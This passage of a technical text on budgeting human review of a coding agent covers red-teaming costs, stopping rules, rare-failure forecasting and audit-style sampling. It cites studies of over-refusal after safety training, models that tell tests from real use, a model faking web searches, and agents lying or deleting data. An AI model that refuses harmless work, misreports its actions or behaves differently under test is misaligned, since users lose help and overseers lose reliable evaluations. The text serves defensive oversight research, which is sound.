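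Adversarial queries cost more than they appear to, because someone has to build each case before a reviewer can judge it, and most attempts fail. The cost $c_k$ of one useful adversarial query therefore includes the failed attempts before it. By contrast, the company's program finds doubtful deletions among actions the agent has already taken, and a reviewer only has to judge them.

### Where the hours go

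Red-teamers spend part of their time trying to cause failures and the rest judging the results and removing duplicates. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) documents all of this work in an early project at Anthropic. The researchers hired 324 crowdworkers to talk to language models and try to make them say something harmful. After each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, so each turn gave two chances to catch a failure. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. The project collected 38,961 attempts, which would take at most about 3,900 hours at that pace. The workers rated about 35% of their own attempts as successful.

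Those ratings depended heavily on the rater. Three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, and Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. On a five-point scale, agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was only 0.32. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's rating raised it further to 0.55. Having a second person rate every conversation would make the results more trustworthy but double the reviewing.

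Duplicates were common too. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attempts. Some workers reused a template and changed only a word or two each time, because they earned more by finishing more tasks. There were presumably far fewer distinct failures than the roughly 13,600 attempts that workers called successful. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a better measure: unique, confirmed failures per unit of time, with experts checking a sample for false alarms.

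Staff must then assess each failure that red teamers find. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how outside experts file each case with the prompt, the output, a category and a risk rating with reasons. Staff then decide whether an existing policy covers the case and whether the output breaks it. If no policy applies, they may have to write one or change the behaviour they want from the model. Ahmad and colleagues call the process resource intensive, and they offset some of the effort by turning finds into automated tests. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they had GPT-4 write a larger set of prompts based on the red team's. Staff can rerun these tests in later weeks without using any more of the oversight budget.

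Models have greatly reduced the human effort needed to attempt attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one model wrote test cases for another, and a classifier picked out tens of thousands of failures. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), written by the makers of a red-teaming tool, says that operators spend more time assembling tests than probing the target. The tool ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with a success rate of about 85%, and marked 232 findings as critical. If a person took six minutes to confirm each critical finding, the checking would take about 23 hours, and nearly all the human time would go to judging and sorting.

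People may still be better at finding new kinds of failure. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an OpenAI model trained to attack other models. On a public set of test environments, its attacks succeeded substantially more often on average than those of human red-teamers. But its developers caution that people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that the model misses. The coding company could reasonably use a model to search for variations on known failures and ask its engineers to look for new kinds.

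### Sessions, teams and instructions

Red-team exercises have no standard size. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found time limits from 30 minutes to two weeks. If one of the company's ordinary reviews takes three minutes, a 30-minute session takes as much time as 10 reviews. Two full working weeks for one engineer take as much time as 1,600 reviews, which is more than the company's weekly budget.

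Teams differ as much as sessions do. Ahmad and colleagues choose experts according to the questions they have about a model. For GPT-4 they gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities, while for DALL-E 3 they cared more about misleading images and bias. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to red teaming in China, more than half of whom had less than a year's experience of it. These teams often did not notice subtle harms to vulnerable users until after release. The sample is small and from one country, but Ganguli and colleagues had a similar problem with a much larger team. Their models had been trained partly on Python code, yet none of the 38,961 attacks asked for harmful code. Their own staff also found a successful type of attack that the crowdworkers had missed.

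The instructions given to attackers also affect how often attacks succeed. Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real red-teaming exercises and rewrote them into 45 versions that varied in which harms they named and how precisely. A single attacking model followed each version against five target models, producing 20,812 usable attacks. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). Short and long instructions had higher success rates (18.0% and 19.2%) than medium ones (14.9%).

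Changing the type of harm to look for shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model, which shifted them by about 1.31. These figures come from simulations without human red-teamers, so the effect on people could be larger or smaller. The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence on type of harm, because each of the five source texts either had them or lacked them, and some other feature of those texts might explain the difference. Still, rewriting a page of instructions takes very little effort compared with another week of searching.

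The number of attempts per successful attack depends on how well the developer has already defended the system. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a set of tasks for training models to put the operator's instructions above conflicting text from less trusted sources. A red team of 127 paid remote workers attacked GPT-5-Mini before and after this training.

| System | Tasks where an attack succeeded | Average attempts per task | Attempts per broken task |
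|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36% | 33 | about 90 |
| After training | 12% | 52 | about 450 |
| After training, with an output monitor | 7% | 43 | about 600 |

The last column divides the average attempts by the share of tasks broken. A company that fixes the failures its red team finds should expect later ones to take several times as many attempts to find, so adversarial search should get fewer reviews unless the remaining failures are worse than the earlier ones.

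### When to stop searching

To decide whether another session is worth the time, the company needs to know how likely it is to reveal a new type of failure. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a similar problem while trying to break the German Enigma ciphers, and Good published their solution in 1953. If $N$ is the number of sessions so far and $U$ is the number of failure types that have appeared exactly once, the *Good-Turing estimate* is

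$$P(\text{next session shows a new type}) \approx \frac{U}{N}.$$

After 200 sessions with 30 types seen once, the estimate is 15%.

The reasoning is simplest if each session shows at most one failure and the order of the sessions doesn't matter. Any of the 200 sessions could then have come last, and it would have shown a new failure type only if that type appeared in none of the other 199, which is true of 30 of the 200 sessions. More exactly, if failure type $i$ appears in a session with probability $p_i$, the expected value of $U/N$ is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$, and the expected chance of a new type in the next session is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N}$. On average, $U/N$ is too high by at most $1/N$, or half a percentage point for 200 sessions.

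This gives the company a rough value for $V_k'$, the marginal value in the allocation formula, measured in new failure types per session. If a session takes half an hour, a 15% chance means one new type for every 3.3 hours of work. The company can compare this with what it would find by spending the same hours on the uncertainty queue. *STADS* (2018) introduced the estimate to software testing, treating each new program behaviour as a new species. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts it to the conditions a machine-learning system encounters in use, and *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses it to choose which of several searches to continue.

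Two hundred sessions are not many for this purpose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee from 2003 that, with 95% confidence, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{N}}.$$

For $N = 200$ that is 36 percentage points, so the true chance could be anywhere from 0 to 51% under the guarantee. The guarantee is very cautious because it covers every possible pattern of failures, but narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 10,000 sessions. The estimate also depends on how people sort failures. If a second engineer decided that ten of the 30 failures found only once were five pairs of duplicates, the estimate would fall from 15% to 10% without any new evidence.

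A run of luck could also end the search too early if the team checks the estimate after every session and stops as soon as it looks low enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper limit that remains valid however often the team checks it. The method works like a gambler betting against the claim that at least 10% of sessions would still show a new type. With one possible bet size, each session without a new type multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.55. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 is at most 5%, so reaching that point is good evidence that the claim is false. The gambler would need 62 sessions in a row without a new type to get there, and each new type sets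 the gambler back by about 12 sessions. The actual method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, because a gambler who started at once would lose almost everything while new failures were still common.

Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, whose failures were sorted into 538 types. The chance of finding a new type began at about 15% and fell slowly. Showing that it was below 10% took 3,045 labelled sessions on average, equal to three weeks of the coding company's reviews. When a cheap automated judge labelled every session and the method used trusted labels for only a random subset, 896 trusted labels were enough, though the number of sessions rose to 8,943. The trusted labels also came from an AI model, so the saving for human reviewers is still a projection.

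Such a guarantee requires sessions drawn from real use, or drawn in some other way with known probabilities so that the team can correct for the difference. When an engineer invents trick repositories, those probabilities are unknown, so the Good-Turing estimate gives only the chance that continuing the same search will find something new. Even this is approximate, because people learn and change their approach. The estimate also treats every failure type alike, so wiping a production database counts the same as leaving a misleading comment.

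### Success rates and failure rates

Suppose the agent lies in 35 of 100 runs on the trick repository. In real work, it would then lie in 35% of the cases where such a repository turns up, but the red team can't tell how often that happens. The company can expect 35 of these lies a week if such repositories account for one in 10,000 of the agent's actions, but only one about every seven months if they account for one in 10 million.

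A success rate also depends on what counts as a trial. In *IH-Challenge*, the same attacks on the untrained GPT-5-Mini succeeded on 36% of tasks but in only 1.5% of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when it makes sense to compare such rates and distinguishes red teaming that measures bad behaviour from red teaming that mainly produces examples of it. It also cites Anthropic's description of red teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before quantitative tests.

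In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to predict whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model. One used difficult prompts from real users that had already made earlier models misbehave. The other took a uniform sample of recent conversations, removed the old model's reply and had the new model write its own. An AI grader then looked for misbehaviour. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of change correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance, while the sampled conversations did so 92% of the time.

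Finding no failures is weak evidence of safety for similar reasons. As Feffer and colleagues point out, an exercise can't rule out harms that participants weren't told to look for. The exercise may also have been too short. If a search reveals a failure in one of every 100 sessions on average, 200 sessions would reveal none about 13% of the time, and the Good-Turing estimate would then be 0%.

The system may also behave better during a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. A repository with one impossible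 task might look just as artificial to the coding agent.

### Forecasting rare failures

Williams and colleagues also used their replayed conversations to predict how often each misbehaviour would occur after release. Across 60 pairs of a model and a type of misbehaviour, the predictions correlated strongly with the rates in real use ($r = 0.91$ on a logarithmic scale) and were generally within a factor of two to five of them. For GPT-5.4, however, the predictions were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, and they were better only for misbehaviours whose rates changed substantially.

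The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix. Very rare failures are a more basic problem, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

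Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small sample by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. A prompt that the model refuses may still have one chance in 10,000 of getting a harmful answer. Researchers can estimate this *elicitation probability* by sampling many answers to the same prompt, or by computing the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful answer. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to follow

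$$-\log Q(n) \propto n^{-\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that they fit to the ten highest values in the sample.

In a hypothetical example, the worst of 100 prompts succeeds once in a million tries, or $10^{-6}$, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000, or $10^{-4}$. Using ten times as many prompts cut the exponent's magnitude from 6 to 4, so the formula predicts that each further tenfold increase will also cut it by a third. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then succeed about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. Testers might therefore be able to predict a serious failure that never occurred in their tests.

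Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Underestimates, which are the dangerous errors, made up 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the average error in the predicted probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

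The forecasts assume that real users will send the same kinds of query as the test does, but attackers adapt and ordinary users find new uses. Someone has to name the behaviour in advance, so the coding company can't use the method to anticipate a type of failure that nobody has thought of. The forecasts also covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test, whereas popular models handle billions.

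Jones and colleagues applied the same forecasts to a small allocation problem. For the same budget, an automated red team could generate prompts with one model or 10 to 100 times fewer with another, and the goal was to find the single most effective prompt. After a trial of 100 to 1,000 queries from each model, the forecast identified the better one in 63% of 223 settings, while always picking the more frequent winner would have been right in 54%. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. A short trial of each search can thus improve the budget split slightly, mostly when the choice matters a lot.

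Engineers also need realistic examples to study, which a forecast doesn't supply. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests whether methods for generating such examples can produce transcripts that show a rare behaviour and that the model would plausibly write by itself. None of the earlier training methods beat simply sampling from the model until the behaviour appears and then training a copy on those samples. For a very rare failure, the first step still requires a very large number of samples.

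### Training on the failures found

Once a red team has found failures, the developer can use them as training examples. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a large randomised experiment on whether this makes models more reliable. The experiment randomly assigned workers either to write questions that a model would get wrong or to write questions with no model involved. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial test sets, but worse on a varied collection of test sets from other sources. One plausible reason is that questions written to fool a model overrepresent its weaknesses and leave out much of what people normally ask.

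With chat models, the usual side effect is *over-refusal*, or refusing harmless requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares training on adversarial prompts alone with training on the same prompts plus an equal number of harmless ones phrased like attacks. The ranges below cover both models trained on the hardest adversarial prompts and models trained on randomly chosen ones.

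| Result after training | 8B model, adversarial only | 8B model, mixed 1:1 | 3B model, adversarial only | 3B model, mixed 1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 2.1–3.1% | 5.1–7.9% | 0.9–1.1% | 3.4–6.8% |
| Refusals of harmless requests phrased like attacks | 74–84% | 30–51% | 90–94% | 52–72% |
| Refusals of plain harmless requests | 32–36% | 14–17% | 44–55% | 14–19% |

Training on adversarial prompts alone made the larger model refuse about a third of plain, harmless requests. Adding harmless prompts to the training set cut this by more than half, while successful attacks rose by 3 to 5 percentage points. But the mixed training set was twice as large, because the researchers added harmless prompts without removing any adversarial ones. A company with a fixed number of labels would have to give up some adversarial examples to make room for harmless ones, and the experiment doesn't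 show how that would affect the model's resistance to attacks.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) comes closer to finding the best mixture. Its developers were training a small Brazilian-Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. When they greatly increased the number of refusal examples without changing the amount of general data, its share fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. They then tested shares from 10% to 60%. Shares of 30%, 40% and 50% gave the best balance, with almost identical combined scores. At 40%, the model handled 93.8% of harmful requests safely and refused 8.8% of harmless ones. These percentages match 15 out of 16 and 3 out of 34, so the tests were probably too small to identify the precise optimum, although the damage at 10% fits the other results.

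More safety data does not always improve safety. *DataRx* (2026) reports experiments that mixed safety examples into training on mathematics problems. A larger share of safety examples generally made attacks less successful and over-refusal more common. With one dataset, a few examples helped a great deal, but adding more sometimes made attacks succeed more often. The researchers suggest that the examples covered too few types of risk and that the model learned those too narrowly.

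For a coding agent, the equivalent of over-refusal would be stopping and reporting that a task is impossible whenever a test is merely difficult. If the company trains the agent on its failures in trick repositories, it should probably include a similar number of hard but possible conversions, along with ordinary work. Some of the ordinary work can come from actions that reviewers have already approved in random checks, without using any more of the oversight budget.

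## Typical-case queries and random audits

To estimate how many of the week's 1,000,000 actions went wrong, the company needs typical-case queries, such as the one about the renamed variable, which a random number generator picked. Most of the method comes from financial auditors and bank examiners, who have long had to judge many routine records from small samples.

### Known chances of selection

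The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises US national banks. In a worked example from the OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a bank has 100 troubled loans, some of which it may have put in the wrong accounting category. Examiners choose 24 of the loans by judgement and find five errors.

| Type of loan | Loans | Examined | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90 days past due | 50 | 10 | 1 |
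| Rated substandard | 46 | 10 | 0 |
| Rated doubtful | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Poorly rated and past due | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Five errors in 24 loans is 21%, but the examiners took every loan from the two riskiest groups and only about a fifth of the rest. The OCC forbids them to estimate an error rate for all 100 loans from such a sample. If they had picked the ten loans in each large group at random, each past-due loan would have had a one-in-five chance of selection. The one error found among them would then count as five, and the estimate would be 5 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 9 errors, or 9%. Even if the loans and errors were the same in both cases, random selection would allow this estimate because the examiners would know how likely each loan was to be chosen, and therefore how many loans it represents.

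The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US federal government for Congress, has a similar rule in its *Financial Audit Manual* (GAO, 2026). Auditors must deal with any misstatement found in a targeted selection, but may not project the result onto untested items. Picking items with no particular pattern in mind doesn't justify projecting the result either. If a reviewer scrolls through the agent's log and stops at whatever looks ordinary, nobody can calculate how far the result might be from the truth, because nobody knows what makes that reviewer stop.

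The list being sampled must also be complete. *AS 2315*, a US auditing standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), points out that a sample of recorded sales can't reveal a sale that someone left out. To find those, an auditor samples shipping documents and checks whether each shipment appears in the accounts. Similarly, if the coding agent writes its own log, a sample from that log can't reveal any action missing from it. A sample from the version-control system or the cloud provider's records would be safer.

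A single random sample of 1,000 actions can show how often the agent deletes data without permission, how often it misreports its work and how often the monitors are wrong, whereas a repository built to trick the agent usually tests for only one fault.

### The rule of three

Suppose the company reviews 1,000 random actions and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, a clean sample of $n$ actions has probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit, $p_u$, is the rate at which a clean sample would be only 5% likely:

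$$(1-p_u)^n = 0.05, \qquad p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For 1,000 clean reviews, the exact limit is 0.299% and the *rule of three* gives 0.3%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, medical researchers have used the rule since at least 1975 to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no one in a trial had. The rule also fits the PCAOB's example for company auditors, in which 60 items without an error support a limit of 5%.

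A failure rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures a week. The limit on the failure rate depends on the number of reviews and hardly at all on the number of actions, so 1,000 clean reviews give the same 0.3% limit for an agent that takes a billion actions. Lowering it to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean reviews, which would use the company's whole review budget for nearly six years. The company could combine clean reviews from different weeks, but only while the agent and its work stay much the same.

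One failure in the sample raises the limit from about $3/n$ to $4.7/n$, and two raise it to $6.3/n$. A manager who sees one failure in 1,000 actions may want to review another 500 in the hope of a lower limit. GAO doesn't let auditors extend a failed sample and then judge it by the ordinary tables. Doing this only after bad results would give the auditor a second chance to pass, and the limit would no longer have its stated 95% confidence. The betting method that Li and colleagues tested on coding sessions avoids this problem because its limit stays valid however often the team checks the results.

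The limit also covers only failures that reviewers recognise. If they miss half of the failures they review, 1,000 clean reviews support a limit of 0.6%.

Auditors who are looking for fraud often start from the other end. In *discovery sampling*, they choose a rate they could not tolerate and the probability with which they want to catch at least one case if the rate is that high. For a large population, the number of items follows from

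$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)},$$

where $C$ is the desired probability. A 95% chance of catching a 1% problem takes 299 items. Small populations need fewer, since each item checked leaves fewer places for an error to be. An example in GAO's *Statistical Sampling* has 500 records with five errors, and 225 checks are enough for a 95% chance of finding one. The auditors stop at the first error and may then extend the review to the entire population. If they find none, they conclude that the rate is below the intolerable level.

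Discovery sampling could suit a small group of dangerous actions, such as 500 deletions a week from production databases, but it works badly on the full million actions.

| True failure rate | Failures a week | Chance that 1,000 random reviews include one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3,000 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1% |

A company that relied on random review alone would probably go more than a year without seeing a failure that happens ten times a week.

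### Strata and Neyman allocation

The company can get a better estimate from the same 1,000 reviews if it knows which actions are more likely to fail. Suppose 950,000 of the week's actions are routine and fail 0.1% of the time, while 50,000 use special privileges, such as access to production systems, and fail 5% of the time. Then 950 routine actions and 2,500 privileged ones fail each week, 3,450 in all.

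In *stratified sampling*, the company samples each group, or *stratum*, separately. It multiplies each stratum's failure rate by the number of actions there and adds up the results. Let stratum $h$ contain $N_h$ of the $N$ actions and receive $n_h$ reviews, and let $S_h$ be the standard deviation of the outcomes in it. For a yes-or-no outcome with failure rate $p_h$, $S_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. The variance of the estimated overall rate is about

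$$\sum_h \left(\frac{N_h}{N}\right)^2 \frac{S_h^2}{n_h}.$$

Making the last hour equally useful in every stratum gives *Neyman allocation*, which is the earlier rule for dividing human answers among survey questions, in another notation:

$$n_h \propto \frac{N_h S_h}{\sqrt{c_h}},$$

where $c_h$ is the cost of one review. At equal cost, $N_h S_h$ is about 30,030 for routine actions and 10,900 for privileged ones, so the company should review 734 routine and 266 privileged actions. The standard error below is the typical distance between the estimate and the true 3,450 failures.

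| Method | Routine reviews | Privileged reviews | Standard error, failures a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 950 | about 50 | 1,854 |
| Proportional strata | 950 | 50 | 1,823 |
| Equal strata | 500 | 500 | 1,429 |
| Neyman allocation | 734 | 266 | 1,294 |

Fixing the shares in proportion to traffic gains almost nothing over a simple random sample. Neyman allocation cuts the standard error by 29%, and a proportional split would need nearly 2,000 reviews to do as well. Privileged actions fail 50 times as often as routine ones, but the best chance of reviewing one is only about seven times as high, because the standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of the failure rate. (A square root also appears in the search for a single rare offender, where the purpose is to catch someone and not to measure a rate.)

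The best split depends on how long each review takes and what the company wants to estimate. If a privileged action takes four times as long to judge as a routine one, the same reviewer time should cover about 579 routine and 105 privileged actions. If instead a privileged failure does ten times as much harm as a routine one and the company wants to estimate total harm, the best split is about 216 routine reviews and 784 privileged ones.

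None of these splits guarantees a useful answer for each group. The OCC tells examiners who need a separate conclusion about one part of a loan portfolio to treat that part as its own population, with its own sample size. If 50 reviews of privileged actions found no failures, the upper bound on their failure rate would be about 6%; with 266 such reviews, it would be about 1.1%. If the company has promised customers that privileged actions fail less than 1% of the time, it needs about 300 reviews of them with no failures, whatever number the formula gives for estimating the overall rate.

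### Horvitz-Thompson weighting

A company can go further and give every action its own chance of review. Let $\pi_i$ be the chance that action $i$ reaches a person, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the action is a failure and 0 otherwise. The *Horvitz-Thompson estimate* of the total number of failures, which dates from 1952, is

$$\hat T = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Action $i$ adds $y_i/\pi_i$ to the estimate with probability $\pi_i$ and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds $y_i$. The sum is therefore right on average as long as every $\pi_i$ is above zero. In the Neyman split, each routine failure that reviewers find counts as about 1,294 failures, and each privileged one counts as about 188. If they find one routine failure and 13 privileged ones, the estimate is about 3,740 failures.

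This allows uncertainty-seeking queries to help measure the overall failure rate. Suppose the monitors disagree on 2,000 actions a week. The company could review each of those with probability one in four and each of the other 998,000 with probability one in 2,000, for a total of about 1,000 reviews. A failure in the first group would count as four and a failure in the second as 2,000. If the company instead reviewed only the 1,000 most doubtful actions every week, the rest would have no chance of selection, and no weighting could recover the overall rate.

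Very small chances create a different difficulty. When each action enters the sample independently, the variance of the estimate is

$$\sum_i y_i\,\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}.$$

If all five monitors miss 100 false reports a week, and each report has a one in 100,000 chance of review, the reviewers see none of them in nearly every week, and the estimate is 100 too low. About once in 19 years they see one, and that week's estimate jumps by 100,000. The method is unbiased, so these errors average out over many centuries, but the weekly standard error from these 100 failures alone is about 3,160. The largest errors come from failures that the scoring program rated safe, which the company cannot recognise in advance.

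Giving every action a minimum chance of review limits the error. If the company draws 300 of its 1,000 reviews from all actions equally, every action has at least three chances in 10,000 of being reviewed, no failure counts as more than about 3,300, and the standard error from the trusted false reports falls to about 580. That is still large compared with 100 failures. Drawing all 1,000 reviews equally would reduce the standard error to about 320, so targeting makes the estimate less precise even after the correction.

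*Select, Label, Evaluate* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of weighting to test language models with fewer human labels. It compared several ways of choosing informative test cases on 18 datasets, for tasks such as sorting news stories and summarising articles. In the best cases, getting within 1% of the score on the full test set took up to 95% fewer labels, though no method was best everywhere. The study measured overall accuracy on test sets of a few hundred to 30,000 cases, and a 1% error would be too large for measuring the coding agent's 0.345% failure rate. The procedure also adds the highest-scoring cases at each step, which is hard to reconcile with a correction that needs every case to have had a known chance of being chosen.

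### Sampling by money at risk

Auditors usually care more about some records than others. In *monetary-unit sampling*, each dollar in the accounts has the same chance of selection, and the auditor checks every record that contains a selected dollar. The auditor is therefore 100 times as likely to check a $10,000 invoice as a $100 one, unless the larger invoice is already certain to be selected.

Suppose the company can put a dollar figure on the most damage each action could do, and the figures add up to $10 million a week. A program lines up the dollars and selects every 10,000th from a random start, which gives 1,000 selections. An action with $100 at risk has a 1% chance of review, and any action with $10,000 or more at risk is certain to be reviewed. If reviewers find that the $100 action did $40 of damage, it adds 40% of the $10,000 interval, or $4,000, to the estimate of the week's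 damage. Horvitz-Thompson weighting gives the same result, since $40 divided by 1% is $4,000. If reviewers find no damage in any of the selections, the rule of three applies to dollars, and the week's damage is at most about $30,000 with 95% confidence.

GAO recommends the method when auditors mainly want to detect overstated amounts and expect few errors, because it then needs the smallest sample. The agency's own auditors use it when they expect errors in no more than 10% of the units, and usually switch to another method when they expect errors in more than 30%. The method requires that no record be wrong by more than its stated amount.

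A coding agent could easily break that condition. An edit that the company rated at $5 might wipe a customer's database, yet it would have only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being reviewed. Auditors have the same problem with understated debts, so they sample related records in which the error would show up as an overstatement, such as later payments. The coding company could similarly sample its emergency repairs and trace each one back to the action that made it necessary. This would find only damage that somebody had already noticed.

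An overseer can check all the most important items and still make a statistical estimate. GAO gives the example of auditors who examine every inventory item above $10 million, sample the others and combine the results. The company could do the same with the 600 actions a week that its rules send to a person. Each of these is certain to be selected, so it counts once in the estimate. If the remaining 400 reviews covered a random sample of all other actions and found no failures, the estimated upper limit on the failure rate among those actions would be 0.75%.

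### Cheap AI labels and human corrections

Auditors can also improve an estimate by using figures they don't fully trust. GAO describes an agency whose books show 10,000 small purchases with an average price of $510. Auditors check 50 of them and find that the agency should have paid $70.60 less on average, so they estimate the correct average at $439.40, with a standard error of $6.81. If they ignored the books and averaged the 50 correct prices, the standard error would be $36.14, and they would have to check over 1,200 purchases to get it down to $6.81. The books help because the errors vary much less from one purchase to the next than the prices do.

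*Prediction-powered inference* uses AI labels in place of the books. An AI judge labels all $N$ actions, and people review a random $n$ of them. If $f_i$ is the judge's label and $y_i$ the reviewer's, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}} (y_i - f_i).$$

The first term is the judge's own estimate, and the second corrects its average error. The result is right on average even if the judge is terrible, but it is less precise. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's labels by a number $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. The best value is the covariance of the human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels. Survey statisticians have long known the basic method as the difference estimator. Ye and colleagues, who build on PPI++,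 cite a 2026 paper by Reagan Mozer that makes this point in its title.

Suppose the coding company's judge catches 2,760 of the week's 3,450 failures and also flags 2,000 harmless actions. The company could use its labels in several ways.

| Use of the judge, with 1,000 human reviews | Standard error, failures a week |
|---|---|
| None | 1,854 |
| Full correction, $\lambda = 1$ | 1,640 |
| Best weight, $\lambda = 0.58$ | 1,360 |
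| Flagged and unflagged actions as strata, Neyman allocation | 903 |

With the best weight, the company would need about 46% fewer human reviews to match the precision it had without the judge. Using the flags as strata works even better. Only 82 reviews then go to flagged actions and 918 go to actions the judge passed, even though most of the failures are among the flagged ones. This is because there are so many unflagged actions that a small error in their estimated failure rate changes the total more than a large error in the rate for flagged actions.

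The figures in the table assume that the company already knows how accurate its judge is. In a random sample of 1,000 actions, it would expect the judge and the reviewers to disagree on about three. GAO advises against this kind of correction when differences are so rare, and its rule of thumb would require 65 differences in a sample of that size. With only three, the correction depends mostly on chance, as does any attempt to find the best $\lambda$. The stratified version has the same problem, because the 918 reviews of unflagged actions would include no failures in about half of weeks. The company would have to combine reviews from many weeks before it could rely on the estimate.

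AI labels also cost something, and a poor judge may not be worth running. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how many cases to send to people when the total budget covers both kinds of label. Let $c_g$ be the cost of an AI label, $c_h$ the cost of a human one, $V$ the variance of the human labels and $E$ the AI's mean squared error. If every case has the same chance of human review, the best chance is

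$$\pi = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{E}{V-E}}.$$

If an AI label costs a hundredth as much as a human one and $E$ is a fifth of $V$, people should label 5% of the cases. Once $E$ exceeds $V c_h/(c_h+c_g)$, the AI labels are a waste of money and people should label everything the budget allows. A judge for rare failures can easily be that bad. With a true failure rate of 0.345%, a judge that wrongly flags just 0.4% of harmless actions already has a larger $E$ than $V$, even if it catches every real failure. (A free judge could still help with a smaller $\lambda$, which this formula doesn't consider.)

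When the AI is more reliable on some cases than others, Angelopoulos and colleagues make each case's chance of human review proportional to the square root of the AI's expected squared error on it, and always send the most doubtful cases to people. This resembles an uncertainty queue, but every case keeps some chance of selection, so the company can still estimate a rate. The gain depends on how well the AI's uncertainty matches its real errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that the ideal rule is hard to reach in practice because uncertainty estimates are imperfect and there are no human labels at the start.

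### Learning where human labels are needed

Neyman's rule requires the spread within each group before the sampling begins. The method that Ye and colleagues tested on survey questions learns it along the way. The program starts with three human answers per question. From these it estimates $\hat A_q$, the variation that the AI predictions leave unexplained, and adds a margin $\kappa_q$ for how poorly it knows that figure. The next human label goes to the question with the highest value of

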